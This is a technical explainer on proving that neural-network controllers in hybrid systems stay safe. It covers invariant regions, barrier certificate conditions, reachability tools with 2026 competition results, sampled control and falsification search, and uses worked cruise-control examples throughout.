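# Counterexample-guided learning of invariant regions for verifying neural network controllers in hybrid systems

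## What an invariant region proves and how the loop finds one

Counterexample-guided learning of invariant regions is a method for proving that a machine steered by a neural network never enters a dangerous state. The method finds a region of the machine's possible states that contains every starting state, contains no dangerous state, and that the machine cannot leave once inside. A computer program guesses a region from examples of the machine's behaviour, checks the guess over all states, and uses each failure of the check to improve the next guess.

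Adaptive cruise control is a common test case. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, describe a car approaching another from behind in a single lane, where the car ahead holds a constant speed. A neural network sets the rear car's acceleration based on the gap between the cars and the speed at which that gap closes. Constant hard braking would be safe but not much use, so designers train the network to balance braking against other aims, such as saving energy or not falling too far behind. The safety requirement is that the gap never shrinks to zero, however long the trip lasts.

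A million simulated trips without a crash would not prove that the requirement holds. Each simulation starts from one gap and one speed, so a million of them still leave infinitely many starting states untested. Each simulation also stops at some point, and a crash might come a minute later. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central difficulty of working from data, since a finite record cannot capture everything a system may do. Simulation can settle the question only by producing a crash, which shows that the controller is unsafe.

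### The system and its controller

The mathematical model for such a machine is a hybrid system, whose state changes continuously within a mode and can jump when the mode changes. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) defines a hybrid system as having finitely many modes (its discrete operating conditions) and finitely many continuous variables. Each mode has its own differential equations. A guard is a condition on the variables that permits a change of mode, and a reset gives variables new values at the change, as when a timer goes back to zero. For example, a car that switches between cruising and emergency braking is a hybrid system whose state consists of the current mode, the gap and the closing speed.

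The physical part of the system is called the plant. The plant and controller form a closed loop, in which the controller repeatedly reads the state and issues a command that changes it. Once the network's weights are fixed after training, the next state depends only on the present state and on disturbances such as a gust of wind. This also holds for a network with internal memory if the memory counts as part of the state. Safety is a property of the whole closed loop. Limits on the network's output alone are little help in determining whether the car will crash, because the same braking command can be ample in one state and too weak in another.

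A neural network controller computes its command in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Here is a made-up controller with two such neurons, where d is the gap in metres, v is the closing speed in metres per second, and u is the braking command in metres per second squared:

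- h₁ = max(0, v − 0.1d)
- h₂ = max(0, 10 − d)
- u = h₁ + 0.5h₂

Suppose the brakes deliver at most 5, whatever the network commands. At a gap of 60 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, both neurons give zero and the car coasts. At 50 m and 10 m/s, the first neuron gives 5 and the car brakes fully. At 8 m and 2 m/s, the neurons give 1.2 and 2, and the command is 2.2. Each neuron switches on along a straight line in the plane of gaps and speeds. The two lines cut the plane into four pieces, and within each piece the command follows one linear formula. A network with hundreds of neurons can cut its state space into enormously many pieces, and the simulated trips may well miss a small piece with a bad formula.

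An initial set and an unsafe set complete the problem statement. The initial set contains the states in which the system may start, for instance all gaps above 60 m with closing speeds up to 20 m/s. The unsafe set contains the states it must never enter, here all those with a gap of zero or less.

### Why a region can prove safety for unlimited time

An invariant region is a set of states that contains all the initial states and none of the unsafe ones, and that the system cannot leave through any flow, control step or jump. In a hybrid system, the region may have a different shape in each mode.

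The proof works by induction. The system starts inside the region, because the region contains the whole initial set. If the system is inside at some moment, the next event keeps it inside, whether that event is a stretch of flow, a new command or a change of mode. The system therefore remains inside after any number of events, and because the region contains no unsafe state, the system never reaches one. This argument requires checking only single events, though from every state in the region and under every disturbance the model allows, and the conclusion covers trajectories of any length.

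The set of all states that are not unsafe is usually not an invariant region, because some of those states lead to unsafe ones. Suppose a car is 30 m behind another and closing at 20 m/s. They have not collided, so the state is not yet unsafe. But even at its maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs v²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to match the speed of the car ahead, so it will hit that car at a closing speed of at least 10 m/s whatever the controller does. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *losing set* for the states from which an unsafe state is eventually unavoidable. An invariant region must exclude the whole losing set, as well as any states from which the present controller goes on to crash but a better one could avoid crashing.

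For the cruise controller, the fix is to require that the gap exceed the stopping distance, v²/10, whenever the car is closing in. The states that meet this condition form the stopping region. While the car brakes fully, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so a car with 10 m to spare keeps that 10 m until it has matched speeds. The stopping region is therefore invariant if the controller brakes fully along its edge, which the two-neuron network does. At 20 m/s the edge lies at a gap of 40 m, where the network's command is 16 and the brakes deliver their full 5. At 5 m/s the edge lies at 2.5 m and the command is 8.5. Putting d = v²/10 into the formulas gives a command of at least 5 for every closing speed from zero to 90 m/s. This proves without simulation that the controller is safe for unlimited time up to that speed.

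The example makes the method look better than it would in practice because it assumes the network updates its command continuously, whereas real controllers do so at intervals. If commands come every tenth of a second, a car closing at 20 m/s can lose 2 m of gap before the next one arrives, so the region must include an extra 2 m of margin.

It also helped that the region followed from elementary mechanics. Where control theory already supplies a proven region, as it does for cruise control and some aircraft collision avoidance, Teuber and colleagues use that region and check only that the network's commands keep the system inside it. For many combinations of plant and network, nobody has a formula for the region, so a program has to search for one.

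An invariant region must contain every state the closed loop can reach and exclude every state that leads to an unsafe one. Between these two sets there is often a wide band of harmless states that the system never visits. The region's boundary can lie anywhere in this band, as long as the closed loop cannot leave the region once inside. This freedom matters because no algorithm can compute the two sets exactly in every case. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems.

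The main alternative is reachability analysis, which computes a set enclosing every state the system can visit, usually up to a fixed time. Each step makes the enclosure slightly too large, and these errors tend to accumulate. In comparisons by Teuber and colleagues, approximation errors kept the leading reachability tools from giving any guarantee for unlimited time. Sometimes, however, the enclosure stops growing. If all the states reachable in one more step lie inside the set already computed, the system can't leave that set, so the set is an invariant region.

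### The loop in five steps

The program that searches for a region has two main parts, a learner and a verifier. The learner proposes regions, and the verifier either proves a proposal correct or returns a state at which the proposal fails. A proposed region is called a candidate until the verifier proves it correct.

1. Test the controller. Simulate the closed loop from many starting states and look for a trajectory that enters the unsafe set.
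2. Collect examples. The simulated states, the initial set and the unsafe set supply states that belong inside the region, states that belong outside, and pairs that link a state to its successor.
3. Infer a candidate. The learner picks a region that agrees with all the examples so far.
4. Check the candidate. The verifier considers every state, including those that no simulation visited, and searches for one at which the candidate breaks a required condition.
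5. Feed back the counterexample. If the verifier finds such a state, the learner adds it to the examples and proposes again.

Suppose the learner, having seen only comfortable trips, proposes all states with a gap above 10 m and a closing speed below 20 m/s. The verifier returns the state with a gap of 11 m and a closing speed of 15 m/s. A tenth of a second later, under full braking, the gap is about 9.5 m and the car has left the proposed region. This counterexample shows only that the induction fails at that state. It is not a crash, and perhaps no trip from the initial set reaches it. The learner could fix the failure by adding the later state to the region or by dropping the earlier one. Adding the later state only delays the failure, since the car needs 22.5 m to stop. A learner restricted to boxes can drop the earlier state only by excluding all the small gaps or all the high speeds,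 while a learner that can draw a slanted or curved edge can exclude just the corner where small gaps and high speeds combine.

A run ends in one of three ways. If the verifier finds no failing state, the candidate is a proven invariant region. If a simulation goes from the initial set into the unsafe set, the controller is unsafe in the model and needs repair. Otherwise, the loop stops without either result, because no region of the permitted shape fits the examples or because time has run out. In this third case, the procedure in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) terminates "with no conclusions". A failed search is weak evidence that the controller is unsafe, because a safe controller may have invariant regions with shapes that the learner cannot express or the verifier cannot check.

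The proof depends only on the fourth step. The learner may work from too few examples, round its numbers carelessly or use a neural network of its own, and the worst result is time wasted on a bad candidate that the verifier rejects. An error in the verifier, or in the model it checks, is more serious because it can produce a proof of something false. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) acknowledges that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier is unintuitive, but reports that it works on a wide range of problems. Tuncali and colleagues used this separation between learning and verification to handle possible slight differences in how their simulator and verifier evaluated exponential functions and the network's weights. They treated the simulator as an approximation, used it only to generate candidates, and assumed that the deployed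 system matched the verifier's version.

### Where the method comes from

The idea of using a region's boundary to prove safety came from control theory. In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie proposed, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, searching for a function of the state that is positive on the unsafe set, nonpositive on the initial set, and unable to change from nonpositive to positive along a flow or across a jump. They called this function a barrier certificate. The states where it is zero form a barrier between the trajectories and the unsafe set, so it proves safety without computing the reachable states. For systems described by polynomials, they used convex optimization, which has efficient algorithms, to search for a certificate. A network of ReLU or sigmoid neurons is not a polynomial, so this method does not apply to it directly.

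The loop came from software engineering. In 2006 Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, built a system that completes a half-written program. One solver fills the holes so that the program works on a few inputs, another searches all inputs for one on which it fails, and the failing input is added to the set. To complete a program that reverses the bits of a 64-bit word, the loop needed only 59 rounds, although the word has about 18 billion billion possible values. Across their tests, the number of rounds grew roughly with the number of unknown bits in the program, not with the number of inputs. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, proposed the empirical hypothesis that for most problems a few inputs cover all the corner cases. He added that one can construct problems that violate it, where the loop has to go through every input. The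 loop still terminates on those problems because the number of inputs is finite, but that guarantee does not carry over to a car, which has infinitely many states.

Research on control systems combined the two lines of work, and in 2018 researchers applied the combination to learned controllers. Tuncali and colleagues adapted a simulation-guided method that Kapinski and others had published in 2014, and proved that a car controlled by a neural network stays near its path. For verification they used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution, and chose one that could handle the smooth nonlinear functions in the network. They described their work as a first attempt at verifying closed loops of this kind. Later that year, Ivanov and colleagues also claimed to be first, with a different approach that rewrites the network as a hybrid system and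 analyzes the combined system with existing reachability tools.

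## Choosing the kind of proof and writing its conditions

The first decision is whether to look for an invariant region. That search can fail, whereas reachability analysis needs no search. It works forward from the initial set, computing successive enclosures of the states the system can reach. If no enclosure for the first ten seconds touches the unsafe set, the system is safe for those ten seconds.

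Reachability analysis over a fixed horizon, such as ten seconds, may be enough for a task that ends, like a docking manoeuvre, because the proof can cover the task from start to finish. It can also prove that the system reaches a target by a deadline. An invariant region alone can't prove this, since the system can stay in the region forever without reaching the target. But a cruise controller has no natural deadline, so any fixed horizon is too short for it.

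The two methods can also be combined. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) point out in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* that a time-limited guarantee extends to unlimited time if the system is certain to enter an invariant region. An engineer could use reachability analysis for the first few seconds, while the system settles, and a small invariant region around the resting point after that.

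### Why the enclosures grow

Suppose a plant's next state is x + u, and the network commands u = −0.5x, so the state halves at every step. If the state starts between −1 and 1, the command lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that bounds the command separately and then adds it to the state gets an enclosure from −1.5 to 1.5. This enclosure grows by half at every step, so after ten steps it reaches to about 58, while the true set reaches to about 0.001.

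The tool erred because it did not account for the command always opposing the state. Harapanahalli and colleagues warn that careless bounds easily lose this stabilizing effect. They bound the network between two linear functions of the state instead of two constants, so that part of the command can cancel against terms in the plant's dynamics. In the example, this gives the exact result, x − 0.5x = 0.5x.

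The shape of the enclosure causes further growth. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is about 1.4 times as wide. A tool that stores only upright boxes then rotates this larger box, so the box grows by the same factor at every step. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. Tools limit it by using more flexible shapes, or by cutting the initial set into small pieces and following each piece separately. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each of six variables into ten intervals produces a million pieces.

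### What reachability tools managed in 2026

An annual competition shows what these remedies can handle. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks, each a plant with a neural network controller. Every benchmark has a bounded time horizon, from 0.4 s for a double pendulum to 40 s for a spacecraft docking. The controllers act every 0.02 to 1 s, and none of the networks has more than a thousand neurons.

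The table below gives verdicts and running times in seconds for most of the cases. "Verified" means the tool proved the requirement over the whole horizon, "falsified" means it found a violation, and "unknown" means it did neither. A dash means the tool's results do not list the case.

| Case and horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.1 | verified, 0.5 |
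| Cart on a spring, stay in bounds, 20 s | verified, 9.0 | verified, 2.9 | – | verified, 65.6 |
| Unicycle, 10 s | verified, 8.0 | verified, 10.5 | – | verified, 7.1 |
| Single pendulum, 1 s | verified, 4.1 | verified, 0.6 | falsified, 0.03 | verified, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust network, 1 s | unknown, 5.6 | verified, 67.3 | – | verified, 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, more robust network, 0.4 s | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | – | falsified, 0.4 |
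| Airplane, 2 s | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | – | falsified, 1.9 |
| Attitude control, 3 s | verified, 5.2 | verified, 3.2 | falsified, 0.9 | verified, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | verified, 33.4 | verified, 3465.8 | – | unknown, 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | unknown, 95.0 | – | – | unknown, 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard network, 6 s | verified, 411.6 | verified, 134.9 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust network, 6 s | verified, 2.3 | verified, 22.5 | verified, 32.6 | verified, 7.6 |
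| Cart-pole, 10 s | verified, 227.2 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

CORA verified the cart-pole only with the initial set cut to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3% of the volume. CROWN-Reach lists its undecided case as "Balancing", which is presumably the cart-pole, since no other benchmark fits the name. For attitude control, immrax's results table lists a falsification, but the accompanying text reports a successful proof.

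The navigation rows compare two networks for the same robot. The standard one came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Training for the robust one updated the weights using whole sets of states around each training state, to make the network less sensitive to small input errors. CORA needed 412 s for the standard network, because it had to keep splitting the initial set, and 2.3 s for the robust one. So proof time depends heavily on how the network was trained, even when the task and the plant stay the same.

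Both tools that list spacecraft docking failed to verify it. The simulations looked stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety requirement, a speed limit that rises with distance. It is nonlinear in the state variables because calculating speed and distance from them requires square roots. This can't be the full explanation, since JuliaReach proved the same requirement after halving the range of initial velocities. For the cart-pole, Sasaki and colleagues suspect the high frequency of control steps, with 500 rounds of network and plant in ten seconds.

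### The conditions for a system that moves in steps

An engineer who chooses an invariant region has to turn its definition into formulas that a program can check. The usual tool is the barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is zero or negative inside the region and positive outside. Some papers use the opposite sign, so it helps to check the convention before copying a formula.

The simplest case is a system that moves in discrete steps from a state x to a next state F(x), where F includes both the network's command and the plant's response. It needs three conditions:

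- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x, so the system starts inside.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x, so the region contains no danger.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(F(x)) ≤ 0, so no step leads out.

A counterexample to the first or second condition is a single state, while a counterexample to the third is a pair of states, one inside the region and its successor outside it.

*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) gives a stricter version of the step condition, B(F(x)) ≤ (1 − γ)B(x) for a constant γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, each step can use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin, so a state with B = −10 may move to −9 but no closer to the boundary. Setting γ = 1 gives the plain condition. The stricter version rejects some valid regions, but it limits how fast the system can approach the boundary. Imposing it at all states also removes the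 "if", which makes B easier to compute.

### The conditions for continuous flow

In continuous time there is no next state, so the condition constrains B's rate of change. This rate is ∇B(x)·f(x), where f(x) is the velocity of the state under the network's command and the gradient ∇B(x) lists how steeply B rises in each direction. A trajectory can leave the region only through the boundary, where B = 0, so checking the boundary is enough. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) uses the strict condition ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

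If "<" is replaced by "≤", the condition can hold for a region that is not invariant. Suppose x grows at a constant rate of 1 and B(x) = x³, so the region is x ≤ 0. At the boundary, the rate of change of B is 3x² = 0, which satisfies the weaker condition, but x still passes through zero and leaves the region. This can happen because the gradient of B is zero at the boundary. For ordinary smooth dynamics, "≤" is safe as long as the gradient of B is nonzero everywhere on the boundary.

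The stopping region for cruise control shows what these choices mean in practice. For that region, B = v²/10 − d. The gap shrinks at rate v and the closing speed falls at rate u, the braking actually delivered, so B changes at the rate v(1 − u/5). (At a gap of zero and a closing speed of zero, B is 0 and not positive, so a verifier would reject the region over two cars that touch without bumping. Counting only gaps below zero as unsafe removes the problem.)

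| Condition | Where it must hold | Stopping region with the two-neuron network, up to 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| ∇B·f < 0 | on the boundary | fails, because the rate is exactly 0 under full braking |
| ∇B·f ≤ 0 and ∇B ≠ 0 | on the boundary | holds |
| ∇B·f ≤ 0 | over the whole domain | fails, because B rises while the car coasts |
| ∇B·f ≤ −kB, with k = 1 | over the whole region | holds |

The third row is the convex condition, so called because the average of two valid certificates is also valid. This property lets convex optimization search for a certificate. *Verification of Quantum Systems using Barrier Certificates* (2023) calls the condition simple but notes that it may not work for complicated or nonlinear systems. It fails here because it forbids any rise in B, however far away the danger is. At a gap of 60 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the network lets the car coast and B rises.

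Kong, He and colleagues (2013) proposed the kind of condition in the fourth row in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems*. It lets B rise, but the maximum allowed rate shrinks as the state approaches the boundary. At 60 m and 5 m/s, B is −57.5, so the condition allows a rate of up to 57.5, and the actual rate is 5. If B starts at −20, it stays at or below −20e^(−kt), which never reaches zero.

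With k fixed, the exponential condition remains convex only if it applies over the whole domain, including states outside the region. B must fall in those states too, but the cruise controller can only hold it constant with full braking, so a car that is already too close can't regain its stopping distance by braking. The stopping region therefore passes when the condition applies only inside the region and fails when it applies over the whole domain. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) describes the general trade-off that stronger conditions admit fewer certificates, while more permissive ones often take more computation to solve. It also shows that two functions can form a certificate together even when neither is a certificate alone.

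A box needs several functions, one for each face. Under the flow condition, a variable must not increase on the face where it is largest or decrease on the face where it is smallest. Harapanahalli and colleagues checked such conditions for a two-vehicle system with eight state variables, where a network with two layers of 100 neurons steers the leader. After a change of coordinates that slanted the box, the check took 0.38 s. The proof holds for unlimited time, but only for a small region around the point where the vehicles come to rest.

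### One function for each mode

In a hybrid system, each mode needs its own function. Zhao, Liu and colleagues, in *Polynomial Neural Barrier Certificate Synthesis of Hybrid Systems via Counterexample Guidance*, give a full set of conditions. With the sign changed to match the formulas above, they are:

- Start: B₀(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state, where B₀ belongs to the starting mode.
- Flow: ∇Bₘ(x)·fₘ(x) < λₘ(x)Bₘ(x) for every state in the domain of mode m.
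- Jump: Bₙ(R(x)) ≤ γ(x)Bₘ(x) for every state x at which the guard permits a change from mode m to mode n, where R(x) is the state after the reset.
- Safety: Bₘ(x) > 0 for every unsafe state in mode m.

The flow condition is the exponential one with a polynomial λ in place of the constant −k. The factor γ in the jump condition must never be negative, so that if Bₘ(x) ≤ 0 before the jump, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the system lands inside the new mode's region. Setting γ to zero would require the system to land there even from states outside the old region, which is more than the proof needs. Zhao and colleagues learn λ and γ along with the functions, because values fixed in advance can rule out valid certificates. A system with two modes and a jump in each direction needs seven conditions, one for the start and two each for flow, jumps and safety.

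A proof that holds within every mode can still fail at the jumps between modes. Suppose the road can turn wet at any moment, and that the brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s² on a wet road, so the stopping distance becomes v²/5. The two-neuron network keeps the car inside the dry region while the road is dry and inside the wet region while it is wet. But a car closing at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop on a dry road and 80 m on a wet one. If the road turns wet when the gap is 50 m, the car is outside the wet region and the jump condition fails. To fix the proof, we must either require the longer distance on dry roads too or show that the road never turns wet in such states.

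### When the network acts only at intervals

Real controllers hold each command until the next reading (sample-and-hold). Breeden and colleagues point out that meeting the flow condition only when readings are taken does not guarantee safety.

A cruise controller that coasts until it reaches the edge of the stopping region and then brakes fully would be safe if it acted continuously, but it can crash if it acts only every tenth of a second. At 20 m/s with a gap of 40.5 m, it is still inside the region, so it coasts. At the next reading the gap is 38.5 m, 1.5 m too short to stop, and the car hits the one in front at nearly 4 m/s.

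One repair makes the condition at each reading strict enough to cover the whole period that follows. Let T be the period, and let η, which is zero or more, bound how fast the rate of B can itself increase while the command stays fixed. Breeden and colleagues require

rate of B ≤ −(γ/T)B − ½Tη

at each reading, with γ between 0 and 1 as before. The proof is short. After τ seconds, B has risen by at most τ times its initial rate plus ½τ²η. Putting in the condition gives a value of at most (1 − γτ/T)B + ½τη(τ − T). Since B ≤ 0 at the reading and τ is at most T, neither term is positive, and the state is still inside the region.

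For the cruise controller, B's rate of change never increases under a fixed command, so η = 0. With T = 0.1 and γ = 1, the condition becomes v(1 − u/5) ≤ 10(d − v²/10). At 20 m/s, it allows coasting only if the gap d exceeds v²/10 by at least 2 m, which matches the extra margin worked out earlier. The two-neuron network easily satisfies the condition at that speed because it brakes fully at any gap below 150 m.

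Breeden and colleagues prove that their extra term ½Tη is at most half of a simpler one, which multiplies the period by bounds on how fast the state and the rate of B can change. A smaller term is better because a large one keeps the system away from states that are safe. In their simulations of a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation, the new conditions let the system complete its task where an older method failed.

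Faster sampling also helps, but is not always enough. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that some sufficiently short sampling period keeps the original region safe, but only if the controller is adjusted. Adjusting an already trained network means retraining it or adding something to its output.

Another approach is to model the sampling itself by adding the held command and a clock to the state variables. During flow, the command stays fixed and the clock runs up to at most T. At each jump, the network issues a new command and the clock resets to zero. The cruise model in Teuber and colleagues has this form, with a controller that acts at least every T seconds, so their proof also covers readings that come early. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) treats timing as a move in a game in which the environment can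 choose how long the plant runs before the controller acts again. These models are faithful, but the invariant region has to cover more variables.

Another option is to compute the state after one full period and use the step condition. The proof must then also show that the path between readings avoids the unsafe set, because the step condition checks only the states at the readings. For example, a robot moving at 10 m/s with a period of 0.1 s advances one metre per step, so it could pass through a wall half a metre thick without being inside the wall at any reading.

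In the 2026 competition, the treatment of sampling appears to decide the verdict on the single pendulum. Its network acts every 0.05 s, and three tools verified it. The fourth, immrax, supports only continuous control and found a violation because a simulated pendulum failed to reach the safe range in time. The continuous model therefore raised a false alarm about the sampled system, whereas it would have given a false assurance for the coasting cruise controller. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) had noted a disparity on the same pendulum benchmark a year earlier.

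### Disturbances and the domain

With a disturbance w, the plant's velocity becomes f(x, w), and the boundary condition must hold for every state on the boundary and every w that the model permits. If the car ahead can also brake at up to 1 m/s², the rear car's full braking reduces the closing speed at only 4 m/s² in the worst case. The stopping distance at a closing speed of 20 m/s then rises from 40 m to 50 m, and the region shrinks.

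Whether a system is verified as safe can depend on which disturbances the proof allows. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can respond with any of several accelerations. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 ft/s, CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified safety assuming the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but falsified it assuming the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. A disturbance can also vary over time. For the unicycle, JuliaReach modelled a small error in the acceleration as an unknown constant, and a proof under that assumption does not cover an error that fluctuates within the same limits. Choosing the limits when the dynamics are noisy or partly unknown is a separate problem.

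The domain is the set of states over which the verifier checks the conditions, typically a box with a range for each variable. A small domain makes the check faster and leaves out states far from the network's training data. But the conditions don't cover states outside the domain. If the region reaches the domain's edge, a trajectory can leave through that edge without violating any condition, and could later re-enter the domain anywhere.

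The usual remedy is to require B > 0 along the entire edge of the domain, so that the region lies inside it. In a discrete-time system, the successor of every state in the region must also lie in the domain, because a step can jump over the edge. The region must also lie where the bounds on the network are valid. Harapanahalli and colleagues compute these bounds for a particular box of states, and their proof is valid only because the invariant region fits inside that box.

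The remedy isn't always available. In the cruise control example, the initial set contains all gaps above 60 m, so no bounded domain can hold it. The engineer must either cap the initial gaps and show that the car cannot drift past the domain's far edge, or prove the conditions for large gaps by hand. The second option is easy in this model, because beyond some distance the car has ample room at any speed up to 20 m/s.

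### A checklist before the search begins

The loop will accept whatever model it receives, and each of these errors can produce a correct proof about the wrong system:

- An omitted mode or jump. List every way in which the dynamics can change, including faults and weather, and check that each has a flow condition and a jump condition.
- A trajectory that leaves the checked domain. Confirm that the region stays clear of the domain's edge, or prove separately that the system can't cross it.
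- A sampled controller treated as continuous. Put the real period into the model, using its longest value if the timing varies.
- A step condition with nothing said about the time between steps. Check the path as well as the end point.
- A disturbance fixed at its typical value, or held constant when it can fluctuate.
- A domain that rules out the accident. If the model allows flow only while the gap is positive, the simulated world stops at the moment of impact and every controller passes. The domain must include unsafe states next to the safe ones.
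- Missing arithmetic around the network. In one competition benchmark the plant receives the network's output minus 10, and a proof that left out the subtraction would be about a different controller. Limits on the brakes or motors belong in the model for the same reason.
- An initial set made smaller to get the proof through. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor correct only after shrinking the initial range of six variables to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.
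- A boundary condition with "≤" where the gradient of B can vanish.

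## Testing the controller and collecting examples

Testing comes first because one real violation means no invariant region can prove the controller safe. Suppose a simulated trip starts in the initial set and ends in a crash. A region that contains the initial set and cannot be left must contain every state of that trip, including the crash, so it can't exclude the unsafe set. A learner would keep proposing candidates for this controller until time ran out, and the verifier would reject them all.

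Falsification is the deliberate search for a trip that ends in a crash. Even when it finds none, its simulations supply the learner's first examples.

### How falsification works

Falsification gives each trajectory a robustness score, which measures how close it came to a violation rather than only whether the car crashed. For the cruise controller, the score can be the smallest gap to the car ahead during the trip. A positive score means the trip was safe, and zero or less means a crash. *D4+* (2025) describes the search as a cycle of three steps: choose a starting state and inputs, simulate and compute the score, then let an optimiser choose the next starting state and inputs. The inputs are whatever the environment controls, such as the braking of the car ahead.

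Suppose training had given the two-neuron network a weight of 0.5 in its first neuron instead of 0.1, so that h₁ = max(0, v − 0.5d). The car now starts braking much later. For trips that start with a gap of 60 m, and with commands updated continuously, the scores are:

| Closing speed at the start | Smallest gap |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 2.4 m |
| 15 m/s | 0.3 m |
| 20 m/s | −6.2 m |

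The first three trips all pass, so a tester who recorded only passes and crashes would have no reason to prefer one speed to another. The scores show that faster starts come closer to a crash, and an optimiser that follows this trend soon finds one. Every start from 60 m at more than about 15.5 m/s fails. (The negative score requires a simulation that keeps running after the impact.)

When a requirement has several parts, differences in scale can distort the score. Suppose a car must keep its speed below 120 and its engine below 4,750 rpm, and the score is the smaller of the two margins. If the speed margin is 20 and the engine margin is 500 rpm, the score is 20 and reflects only the speed, even though the engine is fairly close to its limit. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, call this the scale problem. Dividing each margin by the normal range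 of its variable reduces the problem.

The last step is to simulate the reported violation again with independent software. The annual competition for falsification tools introduced this check in 2021, and *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* says that it uncovered several issues. The validator now checks that the inputs lie in the permitted range, that the trajectory violates the requirement, and that the score agrees with the verdict. In 2026 it rejected some inputs because a throttle value just below a forbidden 61.2 degrees had been rounded up to 61.2 in the results file. It also failed to confirm some violations from a tool that evaluates signals only at discrete moments. Engineers confirm a violation before going back to the controller because a false one would waste a round of retraining.

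### Random sampling, optimisation and sensitivity

Random sampling is the simplest way to choose the next simulation, and it is the baseline that more complex methods should beat. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) divides the alternatives into passive methods, which try to cover the input space well, and active methods, which learn a model of how inputs affect the score. The usual active method is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the most promising input.

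One of the competition's benchmarks is a neural network that positions a levitating magnet. Whenever the target position changes, the magnet must settle near the new target within a short time. Each tool ran ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations. The table shows how many trials found a violation, followed by the mean number of simulations in the successful trials, with a dash where there is no result. ConBO-LS uses Bayesian optimisation, ForeSee combines hill climbing with a search over the parts of the requirement, and GLLMPro prompts the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs.

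| Requirement and inputs | Random | ConBO-LS | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tolerance, free inputs | 10, 39 | 10, 367 | 10, 73 | – |
| Standard tolerance, three constant segments | 10, 277 | 10, 76 | 10, 127 | 10, 158 |
| Looser tolerance, free inputs | 0 | 0 | 9, 326 | – |
| Looser tolerance, three constant segments | 4, 358 | 0 | 5, 809 | 10, 170 |

With free inputs and the standard tolerance, random sampling was about nine times as fast as Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation was faster when the inputs had to consist of three constant segments, so the way a tool represents its inputs can matter as much as its optimiser. The comparison is also a little unfair to ConBO-LS, which had to split its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements on the same model. Random sampling did much worse with the looser tolerance, which makes violations rarer. With free inputs,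 it found no violations in 15,000 simulations, while ForeSee succeeded in nine out of ten trials.

GLLMPro's most striking result was on a car's automatic transmission, where the speed must stay below 120 for 20 seconds. Its first simulation found a violation in all ten trials, while random sampling never found one. The prompts kept the original signal names, and anyone who reads "throttle" and "brake" would try full throttle first. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) likewise claims that language models search much better when the prompt describes the system in words. But the transmission benchmark is more than a decade old, so GPT-5's training data may include it, and I expect GLLMPro to do worse on a new plant whose failures are not obvious from the signal names.

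Reinforcement learning can help because it chooses each input after seeing how the system responded to the last one, whereas most optimisers fix the whole input signal before the simulation starts. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Akazaki, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared both approaches on the transmission, with 20 runs of up to 200 simulations each. For a speed limit, one of the learning methods succeeded in every run, with a median of 63 simulations, while two standard optimisers, simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method, failed in every run. For a rule about how long the car must stay in first gear, the same learning method succeeded in only 10% of runs and cross-entropy in 85%. Gears change in whole steps, so the score for such a rule stays flat over wide ranges of inputs and gives a method little to learn from.

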